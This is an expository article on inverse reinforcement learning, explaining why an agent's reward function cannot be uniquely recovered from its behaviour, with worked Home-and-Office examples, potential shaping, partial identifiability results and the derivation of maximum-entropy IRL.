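# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: identifiability and the limits of sufficient statistics

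## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

To infer a goal from behaviour is to work out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists do this when they infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases. In machine learning, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward, a numerical score for what happens. IRL reverses this by searching for the reward given the behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone observing an optimal controller can recover the objective it optimises.

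The trouble is that different goals can lead to the same actions. Where they do, watching for longer does not help.

### Why look for a goal at all

If a machine only has to imitate a driver on the driver's usual roads, it hardly matters whether it has the driver's motives right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from learning what an agent really prefers, where a wrong reward is a failure even if it produces the right actions.

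Inferring an agent's goals is more useful for prediction than only imitating its behaviour. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the conditions they decide under change, so a model fitted to behaviour under one government policy goes wrong under the next. A forecaster can work out the new rule from knowing what people want, but not from the old rule alone.

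In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that learns to run mazes in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same steps in most of these mazes, so the mouse's behaviour there fits both goals. The goals require different steps only when the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that if mazes that distinguish the goals make up a small enough share of training, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still count as near-optimal by the standard measure. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skill in a new environment but uses it for the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

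Some evidence suggests that describing an agent by its goals helps to predict its behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze; most learned to reach one object and then another. They then put every agent into new mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted which one it reached first. The training had not determined these choices. Yet a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, so 24 scores can summarise most of the 276 preferences. But Brown and Young fitted the scores to choices in the new mazes, not to behaviour in training, where reaching a red cross is equally good evidence that an agent favours red things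 and that it favours crosses.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and this description helps an observer guess what bears will do as the climate changes. But they show that even an observer who sees the utility an agent obtains, and can assume that it acts optimally on its beliefs, can generally only narrow down what it will do in a changed environment. In some cases, the observer cannot rule out any action.

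### States, actions and rewards

Most of the exact results use a model of acting over time called the Markov decision process. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of the next state, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A small example has two states, Home and Office, and two actions, stay and go. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and go always takes it to the other place.

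A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each pair of state and action, so it has four numbers here. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. In the example it is 0.5, so a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. The value function gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state onward.

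In symbols, write s for a state, a for an action and s′ for the next state. The environment supplies the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the policy is π(a | s), the reward function is R(s, a) and the discount factor is γ. The value of a state s, for an agent that starts there, is the expectation

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

and the value of taking one particular action there is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

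Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′.

Suppose that staying at Home brings a reward of 1 and every other action brings 0. The best plan at Home is to stay forever, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The best plan at the Office is to go home. That move brings no reward itself, so the plan is worth half of 2, or 1. An optimal agent would therefore stay at Home, and go there immediately if it started at the Office.

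Real agents are less regular, and most work on IRL allows for that. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are likelier but not certain:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summed over all actions b.

Here Q is the value of the action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. When the positive number β is near zero, the agent picks almost at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best action. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents follow the same form, with an object's score in place of an action's value.

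Cao and colleagues work with a close relative, the entropy-regularised agent. It maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is λ times the entropy (the unpredictability) of its choices. Its policy has the same exponential form, with 1/λ in the place of β, but its values allow for the fact that it will go on choosing at random later: V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Skalse and Abate treat the two kinds of agent separately, since the same reward gives them different policies. For the reward just described, with β and λ both equal to 1, the difference is small:

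| Place and action | Reward | Value if optimal afterwards | Probability, Boltzmann-rational | Probability, entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Home, go | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Office, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Office, go | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

All of this runs from the goal to the behaviour. IRL has to go the other way.

### Three grades of evidence

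An agent with an unknown reward function moves between Home and Office as before, with a discount factor of 0.5. It stays at Home with probability 0.8 and leaves the Office with probability 0.6. How much an observer can learn about the agent depends on the evidence.

The weakest evidence is a finite record of actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the probability of such a record by multiplying the probability of the starting state by the probability of each action under the policy and of each next state under the environment. If the agent starts at Home, the record "stay, stay, go, go" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.077. The reward function affects this probability only through the policy. Gleave and Toyer also note that rewards that fit the same demonstrations may differ only in states the demonstrator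 never visited. For example, a record made up only of days at Home contains no evidence about leaving the Office.

A longer record fills the gaps. Cao and colleagues estimate the probability of an action in a given state as the share of visits to that state on which the agent took the action. This estimate converges on the true probability as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. In the long run the agent in the example spends three quarters of its time at Home, so a thousand steps include roughly 750 decisions there and 250 at the Office. That is enough to estimate the 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.015 and the 0.6 with one of about 0.03. In the limit, the observer knows the full policy in one environment, and further watching adds nothing. Cao and colleagues treat all of this as estimation, separate from the inverse problem, which is to infer the reward from a known policy.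 Skalse and Abate showed that, for the usual models of the agent, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used in the environment it was inferred from. They could give no such guarantee for a new environment.

Learning more about the goal requires observing the agent's policy in many environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose a series of environments and watch the same agent, with the same reward function, in each. For the commuter between Home and Office, an experimenter could make the road unreliable, so that the action "go" sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

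Even then, the reward function is not unique. Amin and Singh point out that, for an agent that always acts optimally, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this as a matter of units, like the choice between dollars and cents, and it seems right not to worry about it. (Scale does affect a Boltzmann-rational agent, since doubling all its rewards makes it favour better actions more strongly, exactly as doubling β would.) The ambiguity that matters is between rewards that give the same policy in one environment and different policies in another.

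### A coin with one unknown, and with two

The gap between knowing the policy and knowing the reward has a counterpart in coin tossing, where it is easier to see.

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and someone tosses it n times and gets h heads. The probability of the exact sequence is pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, so once we know n and h, the order of the tosses gives no more information about p. The number of heads is therefore a sufficient statistic for p, meaning that it keeps all the information about p that the tosses contain. The probability p is also identifiable, which means that different values of p give different distributions of the data. As the number of tosses grows, the share of heads converges to p.

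Now suppose a machine tosses two coins out of sight, with unknown biases p₁ and p₂, and displays heads only if both land heads. The display behaves like a single coin with bias p₁p₂, so a sequence of n displays with h heads has probability (p₁p₂)ʰ(1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The number of heads is still sufficient for the pair of biases, because the order adds no information. But the pair is not identifiable, because biases of 0.5 and 1 give every sequence the same probability as biases of 0.625 and 0.8. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data about the parameters, but even the full data may not be enough to determine them.

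Marchand (2026), in *On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable Binomial model*, worked out what a Bayesian statistician would conclude if she started with a probability for every possible answer (a prior) and updated it on the data. Suppose her prior treats p₁ and p₂ as independent, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each. If half the displays are heads, her estimate of p₁ settles at 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.72. After 100,000 tosses and 50,000 heads, she knows that p₁p₂ is very close to 0.5, but p₁ may still lie almost anywhere between 0.5 and 1. p₁ is therefore called partially identifiable, which means that the data only narrow it to a set of values.

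Her starting assumptions determine where in that set her estimate of 0.72 falls. If she had started with a prior density for p₁ proportional to p₁, and kept the same prior for p₂, the same tosses would have led her to estimates of about 0.75 for p₁ and 0.69 for p₂. She could not learn which prior was better from any number of further tosses.

*Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) describes the same problem for a noisy signal. A hidden variable takes the value +1 or −1, and the observer sees only an unreliable copy of it. Even infinitely many observations determine only the product of two quantities, one measuring how lopsided the hidden variable is and the other how faithful the copy is. A very lopsided variable with heavy noise can therefore look the same as a more balanced one with light noise. To tell them apart, the observer needs additional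 information, such as observations of the hidden variable together with its copy, or good prior knowledge of one of the two quantities.

### What does the agent want?

In the Home and Office example, the policy plays the same role as the product p₁p₂. An observer who watches for long enough can learn the policy as precisely as she likes. It consists of two free probabilities, 0.8 for staying at Home and 0.6 for leaving the Office, which depend on four unknown rewards.

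Different rewards can explain the agent's behaviour. The natural guess is that it likes staying at Home. The reward in the table, 1 for staying there and 0 for anything else, nearly fits the observed probabilities, giving 0.82 and 0.62 for a Boltzmann-rational agent and 0.79 and 0.59 for an entropy-regularised one. A long enough record would reveal the difference, but small changes to the four rewards would remove it. An entropy-regularised agent that is indifferent to staying in either place, but likes the trip home and dislikes the trip out, can have exactly the same policy. Offering the agent a single free lift to the Office, which spares it the trip out, would help distinguish the two explanations. If it likes staying at Home, it will usually refuse, and if it only dislikes the trip out, it will more often than not accept. But nobody has offered it a lift, and the observer can't tell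 which explanation is right from the two probabilities alone.

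## Which goals explain the same behaviour?

Economists faced this problem before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a shopper's preferences from her purchases. If she buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she reveals that she prefers tea. Her purchases reveal how she ranks the goods but not how much more she likes one than another, so any scores that give the same ranking explain her purchases equally well.

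Kalman's question was about the weights in a quadratic cost, such as one weight times the squared error plus another times the squared effort. Doubling both weights, for example, does not change the best behaviour. Cao and colleagues credit him with the more general observation that optimal behaviour shows only that the chosen actions were among the best available, not that they were the only best ones.

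*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Suppose the agent in the Home and Office example always stays at Home and always leaves the Office, and its reward R depends only on where it is. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying at Home forever is worth 2R(Home), and starting from the Office is worth R(Office) + R(Home). The behaviour is optimal exactly when the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to R(Home) ≥ R(Office). Rewards of 1 for Home and 0 for the Office meet this condition, and so do 100 and 99, or 0 and −5.

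For any number of states, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

P_π and P_a are tables of next-state probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition compares the expected value of the next state under the policy with its expected value under each other action. A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because all actions are then equally good and any observed behaviour is optimal.

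### Units, indifference and real disagreement

Amin and Singh sort these ambiguities by whether an experiment could remove them. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that two rewards that depend only on the state are behaviourally equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability.

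Amin and Singh put the zero reward under the same heading, for a different reason. No series of experiments can rule it out, even though it is not equivalent to the other rewards, because an indifferent agent could have behaved as observed in every experiment. Any method that always recognised indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do have goals. They settle for a method that identifies the goals of every agent except the indifferent ones, up to a choice of units.

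They call everything else experimental unidentifiability. Their example is an agent in a grid of squares that takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x crosses it. Both explanations fit the agent's choice in every square of that grid, but they can imply different choices once someone moves the walls.

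### Rewards that move without changing the plan

If rewards may depend on the agent's moves and not only on where it is, there is a much larger family of rewards that fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and call it the state's potential. Then add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

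R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Every path from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best plan stays the best. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

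Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for staying at Home and 0 for everything else, and we shape that reward with a potential of 2 at Home and 0 at the Office. Staying at Home now gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and staying at the Office still gives 0. Leaving Home gives 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, and going home gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. An agent with this new reward doesn't care where it is, but dislikes the trip out and likes the trip back, and it behaves the same way as the original agent, which enjoyed being at Home. This holds for noisy agents too, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the probabilities of the actions depend only on the differences between their values.

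Potential shaping doesn't fit neatly into Amin and Singh's division, because their rewards depend on states, while shaping adds rewards for transitions between states. If rewards can depend on transitions, changing the environment's dynamics can't expose a potential; that would take an agent with a different discount factor. If rewards can depend only on the current state and action, and not on the next state, changing the dynamics can expose it.

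### All the rewards behind one policy

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping is safe, but not that it is the only way to get the same behaviour. For an optimal agent it isn't. For the entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues found every reward that fits. Suppose the observer knows the environment, the discount factor, the weight λ on randomness and the policy π, which gives every action some positive probability. Their Theorem 1 states that for any function v on the states there is exactly one reward function under which the agent follows π and has v as its value function:

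f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over s′.

It is easy to see why there cannot be more than one. An agent of this kind with value function v chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp((f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)) / λ),

and taking logarithms and solving for f gives the formula. The remaining step is to check that an agent with this reward really does have the value function v. Let V be its actual value function, and let g = (V − v)/λ be the gap. Putting f into the equation for V gives

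exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average of terms no larger than exp(γM), where M is the largest gap over all states. At the state with the largest gap, M ≤ γM, and since γ is less than 1, M cannot be positive. The same argument at the state with the smallest gap shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative, so the gap is zero in every state.

The same freedom exists for a Boltzmann-rational agent, with 1/β in place of λ and, in place of log π(a | s), log π(a | s) minus the log-probability of the most likely action in that state.

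Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. In a grid of 100 squares with five actions, a perfectly known policy provides 400 of the 500 numbers needed to determine the rewards.

In the Home and Office example, with its probabilities of 0.8 for staying at Home and 0.6 for leaving the Office, an observer can therefore choose the values of the two places freely. With λ = 1, five such choices give these rewards:

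| Assumed values of Home and Office | Home, stay | Home, go | Office, stay | Office, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 4 and 0 | 1.78 | 2.39 | −0.92 | −2.51 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −3.61 | 1.08 | 3.49 |
| 2.45 and 1.83 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 and 1.83 | 0.00 | −2.08 | 0.00 | 1.10 |

All five rows produce the same policy. With values of 0 and 0, staying at Home has the highest reward (−0.22). The rewards in that row are all negative because they have to cancel the bonus for randomness, which also counts towards the agent's total. With values of 4 and 0, leaving Home has the highest reward (2.39), and with 0 and 4, leaving the Office does (3.49). The last two rows are the rival explanations from the end of the previous section: an agent that likes staying at Home, and one that likes the trip home and dislikes the trip out.

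In the second row, the agent gets a larger immediate reward for leaving Home than for staying, but it stays four times out of five because Home has a higher value than the Office. Leaving gives a reward of 2.39 and puts the agent at the Office, which has a value of 0. Staying gives a reward of 1.78 and keeps the agent at Home, which has a value of 4, or 2 after discounting, so the total is 3.78. The totals differ by 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the odds are four to one in favour of staying. An action's value combines the immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to, and the policy depends only on the combination, which Cao and colleagues see as the basic difficulty of IRL.

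Adding the same amount to both free numbers, the values of Home and the Office, adds a constant to all four rewards, so any disagreement about the goal depends on the value of Home minus the value of the Office. When this difference is between about −0.29 and 2.77, staying at Home has the highest reward. Above that range, leaving Home does, and below it, leaving the Office does. Staying at the Office never has the highest reward, so the policy excludes some goals, but it doesn't determine which of the other three actions has the highest reward.

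Any two rewards that fit the theorem differ by potential shaping (averaged over the possible next states), where the potential is the difference between their value functions. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity for this kind of agent. The zero reward is no longer a candidate, because an agent with no preferences would choose each action half the time.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

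A policy is only one kind of evidence about a goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares several kinds, using a method that Skalse and Abate later extended. For each kind of data, it groups together the reward functions that would produce identical data, however much the observer collected. The observer can therefore learn which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

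We can also group rewards by their intended use. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy, two rewards belong in the same group when they have the same optimal policies. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose if rewards that the data cannot distinguish always belong to the same group.

An optimal policy is consistent with a very large group of reward functions. Skalse and Abate show that, for any value function, one can set the rewards so that the best actions exactly achieve it and every other action falls short by any chosen amount. Suppose that the agent always stays at Home and always leaves the Office, and let both places have a value of 0. Those two actions then have a reward of 0, but leaving Home and staying at the Office can have any negative rewards, such as −1 each, or −1,000 and −0.001 respectively.

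These two rewards have the same best policy but rank mistakes differently, so perfect behaviour gives no evidence about how bad the alternatives are. If an agent starts at the Office and both penalties are 1, never moving incurs a total penalty of 2 and moving at every step incurs 2/3, so moving at every step is the better mistake. If the penalties are 1,000 and 0.001, never moving incurs 0.002 and moving at every step incurs about 667, so never moving is better.

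A noisy agent makes mistakes, and makes the costly ones less often, so its policy is better evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised policies leave the same groups. Two rewards belong together if they differ by potential shaping or by what the paper calls S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, paying 1 on arrival at both is the same, on average, as paying 100 at one and charging 98 at the other. Rewards for moves that never happen can also take any value. (All of this assumes that the observer knows how noisy the agent is.)

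Comparisons of trajectories are a different sort of evidence. Someone who knows the goal looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A common model of such a judge makes the choice noisy. If G₁ and G₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two stretches, the judge picks the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Skalse and colleagues show that if the judge can compare stretches of any length, the answers determine the reward of every possible move. The judge can compare a single move with an empty stretch, whose total reward is zero, so the odds of preferring the move give its reward directly. This makes it easy to distinguish the goals in the first three rows of the table, which was impossible using the agent's policy alone. With β equal to 1, a judge would prefer one trip out of Home to nothing at all 17 per cent of the time under the first goal,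 92 per cent under the second and 3 per cent under the third.

Some of the ambiguity returns when the judge compares only whole trajectories. If every trajectory starts at Home, shaping changes all the totals by the same amount, so the judge's answers don't change. If there are several possible starting states, the potential must be equal in all of them for the answers to stay the same.

An observer learns less from a judge who never makes a mistake than from a noisy one. If the noisy judge picks one stretch 73 per cent of the time, the two stretches' totals differ by about 1; at 88 per cent, they differ by about 2. A perfect judge picks the better stretch every time in both cases, so the observer learns only the order, as Samuelson did from his shopper. I would not overstate this advantage, because it depends on the judge's errors following that exact formula and on the observer seeing each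 comparison many times.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that go unnoticed | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough to rank all policies there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing every best action | Any new value function, and any penalties for worse actions | Yes | Almost never |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
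| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, rewards for moves the agent can never reach | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Change of scale, rewards for impossible moves, and in some environments more | Not always | Not always |

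### When the ambiguity does no harm

Most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless if the inferred reward is used in the environment where the agent was observed. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a positive change of scale. A noisy agent's policy leaves only the first two undetermined. Every row of the Home and Office table therefore gives the correct best plan, which is to stay at Home and leave the Office.

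If an optimal agent always takes the same one of two equally good actions, the observer cannot tell whether it prefers that action or values both equally. An agent that always stays at Home might be indifferent, and an observer who settled on the zero reward would conclude that all policies were equally good. Skalse and Abate therefore guarantee that the observer will infer the right optimal policies only if the agent sometimes takes each of its best actions.

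Even error-free comparisons between outcomes can be insufficient for choosing between options that involve chance. Suppose a judge ranks a good outcome above a middling one, and the middling one above a bad one. This ranking does not determine whether to take the middling outcome for certain or toss a coin between the other two, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

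Changing the environment is more serious, because it can make agents that behaved identically behave differently. Suppose a driver brings the agent straight back whenever it leaves Home, so that both actions end at Home, and leaving still earns the same reward as before. The future is then the same either way, so only the immediate rewards affect the agent's choice. Agents with the rewards in the first three rows of the table would now stay in 80, 35 and 97 per cent of cases, although they behaved identically before the change.

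Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. If the same three agents gave no weight to future rewards, they would leave the Office with probabilities of 60, 17 and 92 per cent.

Skalse and Abate measure how serious this ambiguity can be, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little. In the original environment, all the rewards that fit a noisy agent's policy are at distance 0 from each other. If the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, the rewards that fit any given policy include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions can affect which state it reaches next.

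Because of S′-redistribution, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can greatly change an action's expected reward. If the reward is 100 in one next state and −98 in the other, the expected reward is 1 when both are equally likely, but 2.98 when their probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent. With rewards in the millions, the same small shift could make the expected reward extremely high or extremely low.

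This worst case is rather artificial. Few people would explain a commuter's behaviour by enormous rewards that happen to cancel out. Skalse and colleagues point out that their version of the result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, so an observer willing to assume that rewards don't vary in this way can dismiss such explanations. But the three agents in the Home and Office example don't need enormous rewards. Their rewards depend only on the place and the action, none is larger than 4 in size, and one change to the journey makes them behave differently.

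## How do exponential-family models choose one goal?

Although many rewards fit the same policy, most IRL programs return only one. A common method for choosing it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the situation, such as speed or distance from home. It then looks for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable, using a type of distribution called an exponential family. Gleave and Toyer described the modern version of this method as the most popular formulation of IRL.

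### The exponential family

In an exponential family, the log-probability of the data is a weighted sum of statistics, apart from a fixed base term and a normalising constant:

p(x) = b(x) exp(θ·F(x)) / Z(θ).

F(x) lists the statistics, and θ lists their weights, called the natural parameters. The base term b(x) does not depend on θ. Z(θ) is the sum of b(x) exp(θ·F(x)) over every possible x, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of Z(θ) is the log-partition function.

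Coin tosses are the simplest case. The probability of a sequence of n tosses with h heads, pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, equals exp(h ln(p/(1 − p))) × (1 − p)ⁿ. The statistic is the number of heads, the natural parameter θ is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and the log-partition function is n ln(1 + exp(θ)). For a coin that lands heads three times in four, θ is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The slope of the log-partition function, log Z(θ), equals the expected value of the statistics, and its curvature equals their variance. If F̄ is the average of the statistics in the data, the average log-likelihood is θ·F̄ − log Z(θ), plus a term that doesn't depend on θ. Its slope is F̄ minus the expected statistics, so the best weights make the two equal. Since a variance is never negative, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, which makes the weights easy to fit.

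For an agent, x is a path through the states and F(x) is its feature counts, the totals of each feature along the path.

### Why match feature counts?

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach a machine to drive by demonstration. They could drive competently themselves, but did not believe they could write down how much a safe following distance should count against speed or a preference for the middle lane. They assumed that the reward in each state is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists known features and w lists unknown weights. The expected total reward of a policy is then

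E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

The last expectation is the policy's expected feature counts, with later steps discounted. Two policies with the same expected counts therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. So a machine that matches the expert's counts does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if nobody knows the weights. An approximate match is enough to get close to the expert's reward. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and the two lists of counts are within a distance ε of each other, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

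The number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee grows with the number of features, not the number of states. One of Abbeel and Ng's test grids had 16,384 squares but only 64 features. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. They note that it may never find the expert's true weights, and the guarantee doesn't need it to. (If the expert also cares about something that the features omit, the guarantee weakens in proportion.)

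For example, suppose an agent starts at Home and makes two moves, each either "stay" or "go". The only feature is the number of moves that end at Home, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and we ignore discounting. Over many days, the average count is 1.5.

If the agent always acted optimally, a positive weight on being at Home would give a count of 2 every day, and a negative weight would give 0. Only a weight of zero makes an average of 1.5 optimal, so we would conclude that the agent doesn't care where it is. Different behaviours can also produce the same average. The agent could always stay at Home first and then toss a fair coin to decide whether to stay again, or it could choose one place for the whole day, picking Home three times in four.

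*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) identified both problems. Many weights can make the same policy optimal, and many policies, or mixtures of policies, can produce the same feature counts.

### The path distribution with the highest entropy

Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the feature counts. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons the counts don't support.

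Let P(τ) be the probability of path τ. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to two constraints: the expected counts Σ P(τ)F(τ) must equal the observed average F̄, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and combine everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ)F(τ) − F̄) + μ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

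At the maximum, a small change in any P(τ) leaves L unchanged, so

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·F(τ) + μ = 0.

Solving for P(τ), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·F(τ)) / Z(θ).

This is an exponential family. The multipliers θ enforce the constraint, but they also multiply the feature counts in the solution, as reward weights would. If we read them that way, θ·F(τ) is the total reward of path τ. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

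To find θ, substitute this solution back into the Lagrangian. What remains is a function of θ alone, called the dual:

g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ·F̄.

The dual is never smaller than the maximum entropy the constraints allow, and its minimum equals that entropy. The dual also equals the negative average log-likelihood of the observed paths, so minimising it is the same as choosing the maximum-likelihood weights.

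In the example, the four paths have counts of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so

Z(θ) = exp(2θ) + 2 exp(θ) + 1 = (1 + exp(θ))².

The expected count is 2 exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)). Setting this equal to 1.5 gives exp(θ) = 3, so the weight is ln 3, about 1.10. A computer can find this weight by starting at 0, where the expected count is 1, and repeatedly adding the difference between 1.5 and the current expected count. The first few weights are 0, 0.5, 0.76 and 0.89.

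| Path | Times at Home | Highest entropy | Stay, then toss a coin | Choose one place for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Stay, go | 1 | 3/16 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Go, go | 1 | 3/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Go, stay | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average count | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Entropy | | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The highest-entropy agent behaves like two tosses of the coin with natural parameter ln 3. From any position, its next move ends at Home with probability 3/4.

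### When outcomes are uncertain

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, the entropy of a path combines the agent's choices with its luck. Gleave and Toyer separate the two. The part that comes from the choices is the causal entropy, the expected sum over time of

γᵗ × (entropy of π(· | sₜ)).

It depends only on how unpredictable each choice is given what the agent knows when it makes it.

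Suppose an agent can choose either a guaranteed outcome or a lottery with ten equally likely outcomes, and we have no evidence about its preferences. Maximising ordinary entropy gives the lottery a probability of 10/11, because the lottery's outcome adds randomness. Maximising causal entropy gives each action a probability of 1/2.

Replacing ordinary entropy with causal entropy changes the derivation only slightly. The constraint on the feature counts is the same, and the Lagrangian is now

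causal entropy + θ·(expected counts − observed counts).

For fixed θ, the observed counts are constant, so the remaining objective is to maximise expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. This is the objective of the entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1. The solution is therefore that agent's policy with the reward θ·φ(s, a). Gleave and Toyer say this resemblance to ordinary planning makes it "(somewhat)" justified to interpret the multipliers as reward weights.

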